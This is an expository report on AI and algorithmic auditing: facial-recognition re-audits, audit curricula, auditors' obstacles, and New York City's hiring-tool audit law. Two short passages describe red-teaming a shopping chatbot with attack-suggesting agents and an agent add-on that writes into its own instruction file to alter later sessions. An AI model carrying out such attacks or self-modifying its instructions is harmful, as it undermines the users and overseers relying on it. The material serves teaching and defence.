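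In August 2018, about six months after publication, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' updated software. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++. They also tested two companies the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for the same group of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos.

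Head and Metaxa's lecture summarises this by saying that companies improved if the researchers had contacted them and didn't otherwise. The second claim is too strong, because Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once. Either company might have been even worse in 2017 and improved since.

If the whole industry had been solving the problem at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have done better by August 2018. Their results, the short interval and the large drops at all three named companies make it likely that the audit contributed, but the comparison can't show how much. The companies were not selected at random, some may already have been working on the problem, and press coverage put them under pressure that most audits don't create. The photographs were also the same both times, so a company could have improved on them more than on other faces.

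Whatever the cause, the drops show that large reductions were technically possible within a little over a year of the first tests.

### How people learn outside auditing

Outside audits need less mathematics than the fairness courses and no employer's permission, so schools can teach them. In November 2025, Penn GSE (2025), the University of Pennsylvania's education school, announced *AI Auditing for High School*, a free curriculum by Yasmin Kafai, Metaxa and a group of teachers and researchers. It has four lessons, on algorithmic bias, audit methods, a TikTok filter and a small programmable device, and requires no coding. Butapetch, Fields and colleagues (2025) estimate in *K-12 AI Auditing Lessons* that the lessons take about two weeks of class time. In the TikTok lesson, students form a hypothesis about the AI Manga filter, which redraws photographs as cartoons. They test it on a curated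 database described by CRAFT, a Stanford site for teachers, so they don't need to use TikTok in class.

The curriculum grew out of workshops. In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 13 teenagers built small machine-learning applications and audited each other's. In *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025), 14 teenagers audited a real product, the image model that TikTok supplies to people who make filters.

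The teenagers noticed that the prompt "basketball player" turned a photograph of a Black woman into one of a Black man, while "tennis player" turned it into one of a white woman. A researcher combined their ideas into a hypothesis about occupational stereotypes. The group chose 25 occupations, wrote four prompts for each and applied them to 12 photographs, for a total of 1,200 tests. They then analysed 13 of the occupations in small groups.

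The researchers coded the same images and reached similar conclusions. They judged 94% of the carpenters masculine and 75% of the fast-food workers feminine, while the teenagers' figures were 92% and 80%. But one pair of teenagers reported that every priest was a man, while the researchers' figure was 83%. The researchers also found appearance hard to judge, and had to drop two of their own categories, including skin tone, because they agreed with each other only about half the time.

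In Penn GSE's *4 Tips for Teaching Algorithm Auditing to Help Students Detect Bias*, Kafai advises that small data sets are fine because experts working at larger scale reached the same conclusions as students. *Learning AI Auditing* gives this limited support. The experts there analysed the teenagers' own 1,200 images, so the agreement shows that the teenagers read the images sensibly, not that a smaller sample would have been enough. In the first week, each group ran about 30 tests, which the researchers thought were too few for strong conclusions. Small data sets are fine for learning the steps, but teachers should probably add a lesson on how chance can affect the results.

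By the end, the teenagers could turn a suspicion into a test with adults' help, choose inputs, count results and explain them to a particular audience. When one objected that "older" was subjective, another proposed counting wrinkles and grey hair instead, as a good auditor would. Several groups examined age, which experts auditing image models had rarely studied. Morales-Navarro and colleagues didn't test whether any of the teenagers could later run an audit alone.

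Teachers also changed how they talked about harmful AI. Noh, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *You Can Actually Do Something*, interviewed five computer science teachers before and after a year in which they helped to write the lessons and taught them. At first the teachers' examples came mostly from the news, such as predictive policing. Afterwards they talked about systems they had encountered themselves, such as car insurance pricing. The five attended two week-long workshops and were paid for their time, so a teacher who only downloads the lessons may gain less.

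University students can go further because they can program. *Auditing Algorithms Lab* (Geiger, 2021) describes a seminar at the University of California, San Diego, in which students learn to collect data with scripts and simulated accounts and finish by conducting their own audits. Geiger expects students to know introductory statistics and requires training in human-subjects research. They practise on systems whose developers welcome audits, such as Wikipedia's moderation software. Students who complete the seminar should be able to run the paired test above, including the sample-size calculation that the school lessons leave out.

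### Legal risk and hidden causes

Geiger's students also read about the law, because many platforms' terms of service forbid automated data collection and fake accounts. Courts have accepted traditional audit studies, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023). But in 2014 Sandvig and colleagues feared that breaking a website's terms could count as a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly a crime under the act.

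Sandvig and other researchers took the question to court. In 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that violating a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in another case. The criminal risk in the United States is therefore much lower than in 2014. A platform can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract, and other countries have their own laws. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants online-safety regulators to be able to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits.

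Audit studies also carry ethical risks because they deceive people and waste their time, which researchers justify by the importance of the question. Two dozen restaurant owners sued a Columbia professor who sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning in 2001 to study customer service. Sending fictitious CVs to a language model wastes nobody's time, though fake accounts on a live platform can still affect other users.

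Even if the law protected every outside auditor, they would still see only a system's outputs. They can show that changing a name changed a decision, but not whether the cause was the training data, the instructions or a later filter. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used US healthcare algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as healthier white patients. Because they had patients' records as well as scores, they could trace the bias to the algorithm's use of the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. A paired test with changed names would probably have found nothing, because the bias came from the choice of what to predict. This is one reason some auditors negotiate for access inside the company.

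## Whether training prepares auditors for the work they do

Most of the courses described so far give students something to examine, such as a dataset, a product they can query or a well-documented case, and teach them what to do with it. Working auditors report that much of their trouble comes earlier, when they try to get hold of the material, or later, when they want someone to act on their findings. Teachers of each method hold that it equips auditors for the job. Three studies give the fullest account of what the job involves, and most of their fieldwork dates from around 2022:

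- Costanza-Chock and colleagues, for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some part in AI auditing. They interviewed ten leading figures and then ran the survey of 152 people mentioned earlier.
- Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. All of them worked in the private sector, mostly for firms that audit other companies.
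- Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including journalists and government staff. They collected their 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023.

All three rely on what auditors said about their own work, and most of the participants were in North America or Europe.

### Data, rules and recommendations

In the survey, 17 of 43 auditors lacked the access they needed to a system's outputs, and 15 lacked access to its technical inputs. Access varied with who employed the auditors. No first-party auditor reported lacking data or technical access, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors, although the survey had at most 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors.

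Data can be hard to use even after auditors receive them. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that "90% of the work" was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. The researchers found no tools for managing or processing audit data. Some auditors who spoke to Schiff and colleagues had clients who couldn't locate their own data or work out which models used them. A fairness exercise that starts with a clean table of decisions, outcomes and groups leaves out most of this work.

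Outside auditors often collect their own data. A journalist complained that the scripts for collecting it nearly always need custom work and constantly break. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using data from volunteers to study its advertising.

Unclear rules were among the most common complaints in the interviews by Schiff and colleagues. Clients wanted to know what a regulation required, and auditors had to tell them that the regulators didn't know either. One internal auditor had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each system fair or unfair, but gave up after some reading. Only 7% of the auditors in the 2022 survey used a standardised framework and set of tools.

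In the survey, 28 of 43 auditors (65%) had no commitment from the auditee to fix the problems they found within a set time. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would leave an uncertainty range of about 50% to 78%. The survey also found that 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. One ignored recommendation is enough to put an auditor in that group, so the figure doesn't show that companies ignore most advice.

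Schiff and colleagues found that almost every audit ended in a technical report, nearly always written for the client's own staff. Many auditors had no specific way to measure whether an audit had succeeded, and some found the question of how to measure success intriguing because they hadn't thought it through.

### Courses and tools at each stage

The table sets the training described earlier, the tools and the reported difficulties against the five stages of an audit.

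| Stage | What courses cover | Tools found by Ojewale and colleagues | Trouble that auditors report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Central to Z-Inspection and outside auditing; computing courses often supply the problem | 43 for discovering harms | Learning which systems are in use; reaching the people affected |
| Choice of standards | Fairness metrics in computing courses; ISO, NIST and the AI Act in professional training | 184 | Vague rules; checklists with little beyond fairness |
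| Performance analysis | Most of a computing course; paired tests in outside auditing; control testing in professional training | 116 for analysis, 42 for collecting data, 12 for controlled access | Missing or messy data; doubts about methods |
| Judgement | Materiality and opinions at BABL AI; conflicts between values in Z-Inspection | No separate category | No agreed thresholds; clients who make the final choice |
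| Communication | Student reports and presentations, with little on what happens afterwards | 2 for communication, 13 for advocacy | Confidential reports; recommendations that nobody carries out |

Some tools belong to more than one stage. The figures here come from the text of the paper, whose summary table gives slightly higher counts.

Courses and tools both concentrate on standards and analysis. This focus may make sense for courses, since new auditors can learn from colleagues how to request a file but will struggle to learn statistics that way. Although there are 184 tools for standards, auditors still found the guidance too vague. The tools include 75 statements of principles and similar documents, and only 8% of the 184 contain any code or data.

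The clearest gap at the scoping stage is in involving the people a system affects. In the survey, 19 of 46 auditors called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two linked to a method that showed any such involvement. Schiff and colleagues likewise found that auditors mostly talked to technical staff, managers and risk departments. Students of Z-Inspection learn to ask who has been left out, but auditors may not be able to apply this if the client won't pay for those conversations.

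### What the syllabi contain

*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) examines what American students study, using 24 syllabi from 16 institutions. Of the 18 graduate courses, ten focused on fairness and four on accountability.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the syllabi and pick out themes. The model was unreliable at simple counts and once reported more syllabi than existed, so they checked its counts by hand. The figures are rough because the sample is small and came mostly from public websites. The syllabi scored poorly on how clearly they stated their goals, so it may be hard to tell what graduates of some of these courses should be able to do.

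*Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) examined 36 programmes. Ethics appeared in 29 of them, but only eight met the review's standard for teaching data provenance, meaning where data come from and what their limits are. None of the seven master's degrees met it. A graduate of a programme that didn't meet the standard might discuss fairness well but not notice that a hospital's records leave out patients who couldn't afford treatment.

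Neither analysis is about courses for auditors, and a syllabus lists topics without showing what students can do after the course. Professional training focuses more on evidence and records, although ISACA's exam is mostly about AI rather than auditing technique.

### What has changed since 2022

Auditors now have more rules to work with. NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the final text of the AI Act all appeared after Schiff and colleagues finished their interviews, and New York City's law on hiring tools specifies which ratios auditors should calculate. But Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can’t See* (2026) reports that audit teams often combine several frameworks because a single one rarely covers all their needs. The difficulty has probably shifted from finding a standard to turning several general ones into criteria for a particular system. Auditors can learn to do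 this, and the better professional courses teach it.

Companies' records seem to have improved less. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), practitioners who handle data for machine-learning systems said they could show an auditor accuracy checks and some bias tests, but many admitted they would struggle to produce the full documentation EU law requires, and one could show only "what we tested last month".

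Gartner also reports that 83% of audit leaders call AI governance a priority for 2026, while only 34% feel confident that they can address it. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and Gartner has a commercial interest in the gap because it sells advice to audit departments, but the finding is plausible. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, Doong and Razli (2025) held a focus group with six senior internal audit managers in Malaysia, who described limited technical skills and resources. Only one of the six worked in a department that included AI in the scope of its audits.

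### Auditing with AI assistance

Auditors can now also hand part of the work to AI, which changes what they need to learn. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming, to find failures in a shopping chatbot. After a short demonstration, each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half the students worked with the agents first.

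With the agents' help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried a wider range of attacks. The attacks they wrote themselves also succeeded more often in the assisted session, 12.9% of the time compared with 4.4% in the unassisted one. They may have learned from the agents' examples, though the experiment wasn't designed to isolate this effect. Thirty-five of the 71 students had no success in either session, but 12 minutes is a short time to find anything.

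The students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded, so part of the improvement may come from the agents' influence on their judgement. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without editing them. When the AI flagged a failure, they recorded the same category of failure 96% of the time. However, the AI flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and they counted only 51 as successful attacks. A student who never edits a draft also gets little practice explaining a finding, and most courses already spend little time on that.

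Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered, whether they could rerun a successful attack after a repair, and how up to date the agents' attack methods were. One said that the job was no longer necessarily to attack systems but to "manage the red teaming agents". The courses described earlier teach little about how to check an AI that is doing the auditing.

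### When the training points to the wrong place

Skill in one kind of inspection may not carry over to a closely related one. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a lesson for two cybersecurity classes at the University of Washington Tacoma. An "agent skill" is an add-on that tells an AI agent how to do a task. Students examined three, each with a harmless script and a risky instruction or setting. One told the agent to save assignment reminders in the add-on's own instruction file, where they could change the agent's behavior in later sessions.

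The students knew how to review code, but when they found nothing wrong with a script, they tended to conclude that the whole add-on was safe. A worksheet, an automatic scanner and the instructor's guidance then directed their attention to what the add-on would allow the agent to do.

Eleven of the 22 students answered surveys before and after the lesson. Their average confidence that they could apply an audit procedure to an add-on rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5. Wen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a measure of learning. Before the lesson, students were most confident about deciding what should happen before someone installs an add-on, but they then tended to get that decision wrong. Gartner's figures need the same caution, because the 34% of audit leaders who feel confident may be better prepared than the rest or may not have noticed what they are missing.

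The lesson is still mildly encouraging for teachers. It takes only two class sessions, and afterwards six of the 11 gave more specific answers about what to check.

### Skills, access and incentives

Many practitioners would say that better courses won't help much, because the main problems are that auditors lack access and companies have little reason to cooperate. The 2022 survey supports this view. Auditors named auditees' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed company lawyers, who they said would rather not know about a problem than have to fix it. Respondents also ranked formal accreditation of auditors among the three lowest of 13 priorities for regulation. Auditors have a reason to oppose accreditation, but that probably doesn't fully explain the low ranking, since 96 of the 152 respondents had never taken part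 in an audit.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that nearly 75% used an internal approach. It suggests that insiders play such a large part because they have access. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) doubted the objectivity of auditors whose clients pay them for a certificate.

However, these studies reveal obstruction much more reliably than incompetence. An auditor knows when a company has refused to hand over data, but not when she has overlooked a fault in the data she has. The students in Tacoma who approved a risky add-on, for example, would presumably have reported no difficulty. None of the ten unmet needs in the published survey results concerns auditors' own skills.

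More access also wouldn't solve every problem. First-party auditors usually have it, and they still describe colleagues who dread hearing from the compliance department. Even full access doesn't help when the company never wrote the documentation an auditor needs.

Skill and access can partly make up for each other. A journalist who knows how to design a paired test needs less from the vendor, and an auditor who asks for three specific files is probably more likely to get them than one who asks for everything. Training can also help a little with incentives, because auditors can learn to get the company to promise in writing, before the audit starts, that it will answer each recommendation by a set date.

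On present evidence, access and incentives probably affect whether an audit takes place and whether anyone acts on it more than auditors' skill does. Skill matters much more for whether the findings are correct, which studies of practice hardly measure.

### A test with known faults

Researchers could measure whether training prepares auditors for their work by planting faults in a system and giving that system to auditors with different training. The class in Tacoma came close to this. Each add-on had a known risk, and the students wrote down a recommendation before and after using the scanner. But Wen and colleagues didn't collect the worksheets as research data.

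Suppose the organisers used the insurer's CV tool and planted 12 faults. Supporters of each of the four views would choose three, so that no method had an advantage. A computer scientist might hide a low selection rate for older women, and a professional auditor might add a route for urgent releases that skips the bias test. An ethicist might remove any way for rejected applicants to complain, and an outside investigator might add a penalty for certain postcodes. The organisers would count the faults each auditor found and the false alarms each raised. They could also give the reports to managers who didn't know about the faults and see what the managers decided to fix.

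The test would need a fair number of people. If auditors' scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 faults, an 80% chance of detecting a two-fault difference between two kinds of training would require this many auditors in each group:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 2² ≈ 25**

Four groups would therefore need about 100 auditors. Half of each group could have only black-box access, while the other half could also see the vendor's records and question its staff. If nearly all auditors did badly with black-box access and well with full access, that would be strong evidence that limited access is the main obstacle. If auditors with full access still missed most of the faults their training hadn't covered, courses would need to change.

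The organisers might also want to know whether access helps auditors with one kind of training more than those with another. To detect an effect of the same size, they would need about four times as many auditors, because they would be comparing two differences instead of two averages. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a procedure for studying how model access, data and computing power affect an audit's success, and how far more of one can make up for less of another. Researchers could add training as a fourth factor.

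Practising auditors chose their own training and have different amounts of experience, so a gap between the groups might have causes other than training. Randomly assigning beginners to a short course in one of the methods would remove that problem but would test only short courses. Neither version of the experiment could show whether real companies act on what auditors tell them, since nobody in it would have a product to launch or a lawsuit to fear. To learn that, researchers would have to follow real audits for a year or more and count the recommendations the companies carried out.

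## Whether legally required bias audits reveal bias: New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools and to publish a summary of the results. The City Council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021. No government had previously required such audits of commercial software. Most research on audit practice relies on what auditors say about their work, but the published summaries let researchers look at the results themselves.

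### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs built with machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the city's rules count a tool as doing this in three cases:

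- The employer relies only on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

The insurer's recruiters open only the CVs that score 70 or more, so the law would cover the tool if the insurer were hiring in New York. If the recruiters read every CV and gave the score no more weight than experience, the law probably wouldn't cover the same tool. An applicant can't tell how the recruiters use the score.

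An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio (the group's rate divided by the rate of the most selected group) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The auditor can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

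The law sets no pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the reasoning is that applicants who can see the figures can avoid employers with biased tools, which should push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

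Comparing scores with the median may not show who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, but 300 men and 200 women reach the insurer's cut-off of 70. An audit based on the median would report a ratio of 1, while the ratio at the cut-off is 0.67.

The consultants who examined the insurer's tool found several things that a New York audit might never mention:

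| What the consultants found | Would the law require it in the summary? |
|---|---|
| Women passed the cut-off at 0.73 times the rate of men | Only if the auditor used the real cut-off |
| Changing the layout moved 17% of scores by more than five points | No |
| A career break lowered scores by six points on average | No |
| The insurer had no data on disability | No |

An auditor may examine more than the law requires. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law doesn't specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

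### What employers published

The city keeps no public register of the audits, so researchers have to search for them. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. The researchers came from several universities and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on hiring discrimination. They released their data and code, so others can check their counts.

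The team found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Because one report can cover several tools or jobs, the 44 reports contained 116 audits, done by 11 auditors. They included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the gap between these figures doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because much of this software may not meet the city's definition.

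Older audits were also disappearing because some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address, which erased the old one. The team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

| What the team found | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
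| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% of audits |
| Test data instead of records of real applicants | 16% of reports |

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The others showed no clear pattern.

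A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of the audits with such ratios were by DCI Consulting Group, on tools from the vendor HireVue. Because of how DCI combined its data, the comparison group was sometimes not the most selected one. In one other audit, the auditor seems to have excluded groups below 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group, but still reported their ratios.

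As with the fairness toolkits, the choice of comparison group can change every other group's ratio. Auditors have a good statistical reason not to compare thousands of applicants with a handful, but readers need to know which comparison group the auditor used.

The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, but some of the test data had no connection with the tool. In at least one case, the auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will give every group about the same result however biased the tool is, so such an audit provides no evidence of whether the tool is biased. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

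Real records can be uninformative too, because auditors may pool them from many employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to share some of the same results. This may be legal, but a reader of JetBlue's report can't tell how much of it is about JetBlue.

Auditors and vendors sometimes drew much stronger conclusions than such data allow. BABL AI, the consultancy whose training course covers audit opinions, marked tools as "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that ended in a fail. BABL AI may have failed some tools whose owners then chose not to publish the audits, in which case counting the published passes would also be misleading.

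### What missing data could hide

When applicants don't state their race or sex, the auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those who were counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the excluded applicants could change the ratios.

Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected a, and another x applicants are of unknown group. If m of the unknown applicants belong to this group, and the tool selected s of those, the group's true selection rate is (a + s) / (n + m). The rate is lowest if all x belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them, so that m = x and s = 0. It is highest if all x belong to the group and the tool selected every one, so that m and s both equal x. Therefore:

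**a / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) / (n + x)**

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

For example, a group might have 100 known applicants, 40 of them selected, while another 50 applicants are of unknown group. If the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5, the published ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. But if all 50 unknown applicants belong to the first group, its rate could be as low as 40 / 150, or about 0.27, if none of them were selected, and as high as 90 / 150 = 0.6 if all of them were. The impact ratio could then be between 0.53 and 1.2. At the upper end, this group would be the most selected, so under the law's definition its ratio would become 1 and the other group's would fall to 0.83.

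In audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8.

That figure assumes that all the missing applicants belong to whichever group is being tested, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. They also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of known applicants, it gets ten of the 50 missing ones. Its rate is then between 40 / 110 and 50 / 110, and its ratio between 0.73 and 0.91. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 drops to 28%.

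The bounds show that many published ratios above 0.8 are compatible with a serious disparity. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule, because both include ratios that were below 0.8 as published, and a lower bound is the worst case, which will seldom be the true one. The milder assumption could easily be wrong too, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

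Auditors could narrow the range with information they often already have. The vendor's records show whether the tool selected each of the 50 applicants whose race is unknown. Suppose it selected 20 and rejected 30. The group's rate is lowest, at 40 / 130, if the 30 rejected applicants belong to it and the 20 selected ones don't. It is highest, at 60 / 120, in the opposite case. The ratio now lies between 0.62 and 1, which is about half as wide as the original range. All these calculations hold the comparison group's rate fixed, and the range can be wider if some of the applicants with missing data belong to that group. The law doesn't require auditors to report selection rates for applicants with missing data, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

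### Counting ratios and counting audits

In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct audit reports in the law's first months, and 96% of the 386 impact ratios in them were above 0.8. This seems much more favourable than the later study's finding that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but the later figure counts audits rather than individual ratios.

Most of the difference probably comes from the unit of counting. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all 14 combinations has 23 ratios. If each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

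**1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 61%**

Real audits often leave out small groups, and their ratios aren't independent because the same people are counted in more than one ratio. But the calculation shows that both studies can be right. The studies also covered different sets of audits.

Vendors will prefer to count ratios and critics will prefer to count audits, but both counts can mislead. The most selected group in each of the three sets of comparisons has a ratio of 1 by definition, so at least three of the 23 ratios can never fall below 0.8, and counting them makes a tool look better. But an auditor who makes 20 comparisons will often find a low ratio by chance, so a summary should also give each group's size and an interval around its ratio.

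### Pooling different jobs

Combining data from different jobs can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% of white and 60% of Black applicants for another. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, both pooled rates are 50% and the ratio is 1, although the ratio for each job is 0.67.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this kind of masking in real decisions. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that screened candidates with games from pymetrics, the company at the centre of the earlier dispute over what counts as a third-party audit. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, before the New York law took effect. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

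Across all applications, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. The team then examined each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. It counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

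On this measure, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications.

This is stronger evidence than the published audits can provide, because it comes from records of individual decisions. But it covers only one vendor, whose games may produce different results from a CV-screening tool, and about 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race. The team also had no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so it couldn't tell whether employers could have justified the differences.

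Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers. Their recommendation seems right, although the ratios for small positions will be very uncertain. An auditor could report the pooled ratio and the ratio for each position large enough to analyse, and state how many positions were too small.

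The law does not require auditors to check whether a vendor's tools repeatedly reject the same people. Of applicants who sought ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. An audit of one employer's tool could not detect this pattern.

### Employers that publish nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

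It is tempting to conclude that some 95% of employers were ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know this, and call the situation "null compliance". An employer with no published audit might:

- not use a covered tool;
- use one without having heard of the law;
- have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit that it is keeping private to reduce its legal risk;
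- send its notices to applicants by email or post, which the law permits;
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these employers break the law and some don't, but an applicant can't tell which. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply, but not those that don't.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, and the law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If it means one tool, the maximum penalty is 365 × $1,500 = $547,500 a year per tool. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring one. The federal government's recent retreat from disparate-impact cases may have made employers less worried about lawsuits, though private plaintiffs can still sue.

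If employers with clean results are more likely to publish them, the public record will look better than actual hiring. Suppose 200 employers use covered tools and half would get clean results. If 10% of the employers with clean results publish them, but only 2% of the others do, the public will see ten clean audits and two poor ones, which is 83% clean when the true figure is 50%. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. But the selection can't be complete, because many employers in the later study published at least one ratio below 0.8.

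Auditors also had complaints. In *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), 16 experts and practitioners described working under the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute carried out the research with the US institute Data & Society in late 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The study concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system.

The auditors reported serious trouble getting the data they needed. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, but the law places duties only on employers, so the employer commissioning the audit may not control the records. Interviewees also feared that the law's vague wording would let employers pick favourable data or comply in name only. Interviews can't establish how often that happened, but the random test scores suggest the concern was reasonable.

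*Auditing Work* traces part of the vagueness to how the city wrote its rules. Public comments on the drafts show that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and helped limit the audits to race and sex, so employers don't have to test for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy.

### How the city has enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective".

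DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to 311, the city's information line, were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants have no grounds for complaint.

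The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

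The 17 were potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one, so it doesn't follow that half of the 32 companies broke the law. But the gap between one and 17 is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had also taken its list of companies from research by Cornell University and the ACLU on published audits. An employer that had published nothing was not on the list, so a company could avoid this review by ignoring the law completely.

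The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Null compliance makes the first point unconvincing, since an employer that breaks the law by publishing nothing leaves no evidence on its website. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways to find violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

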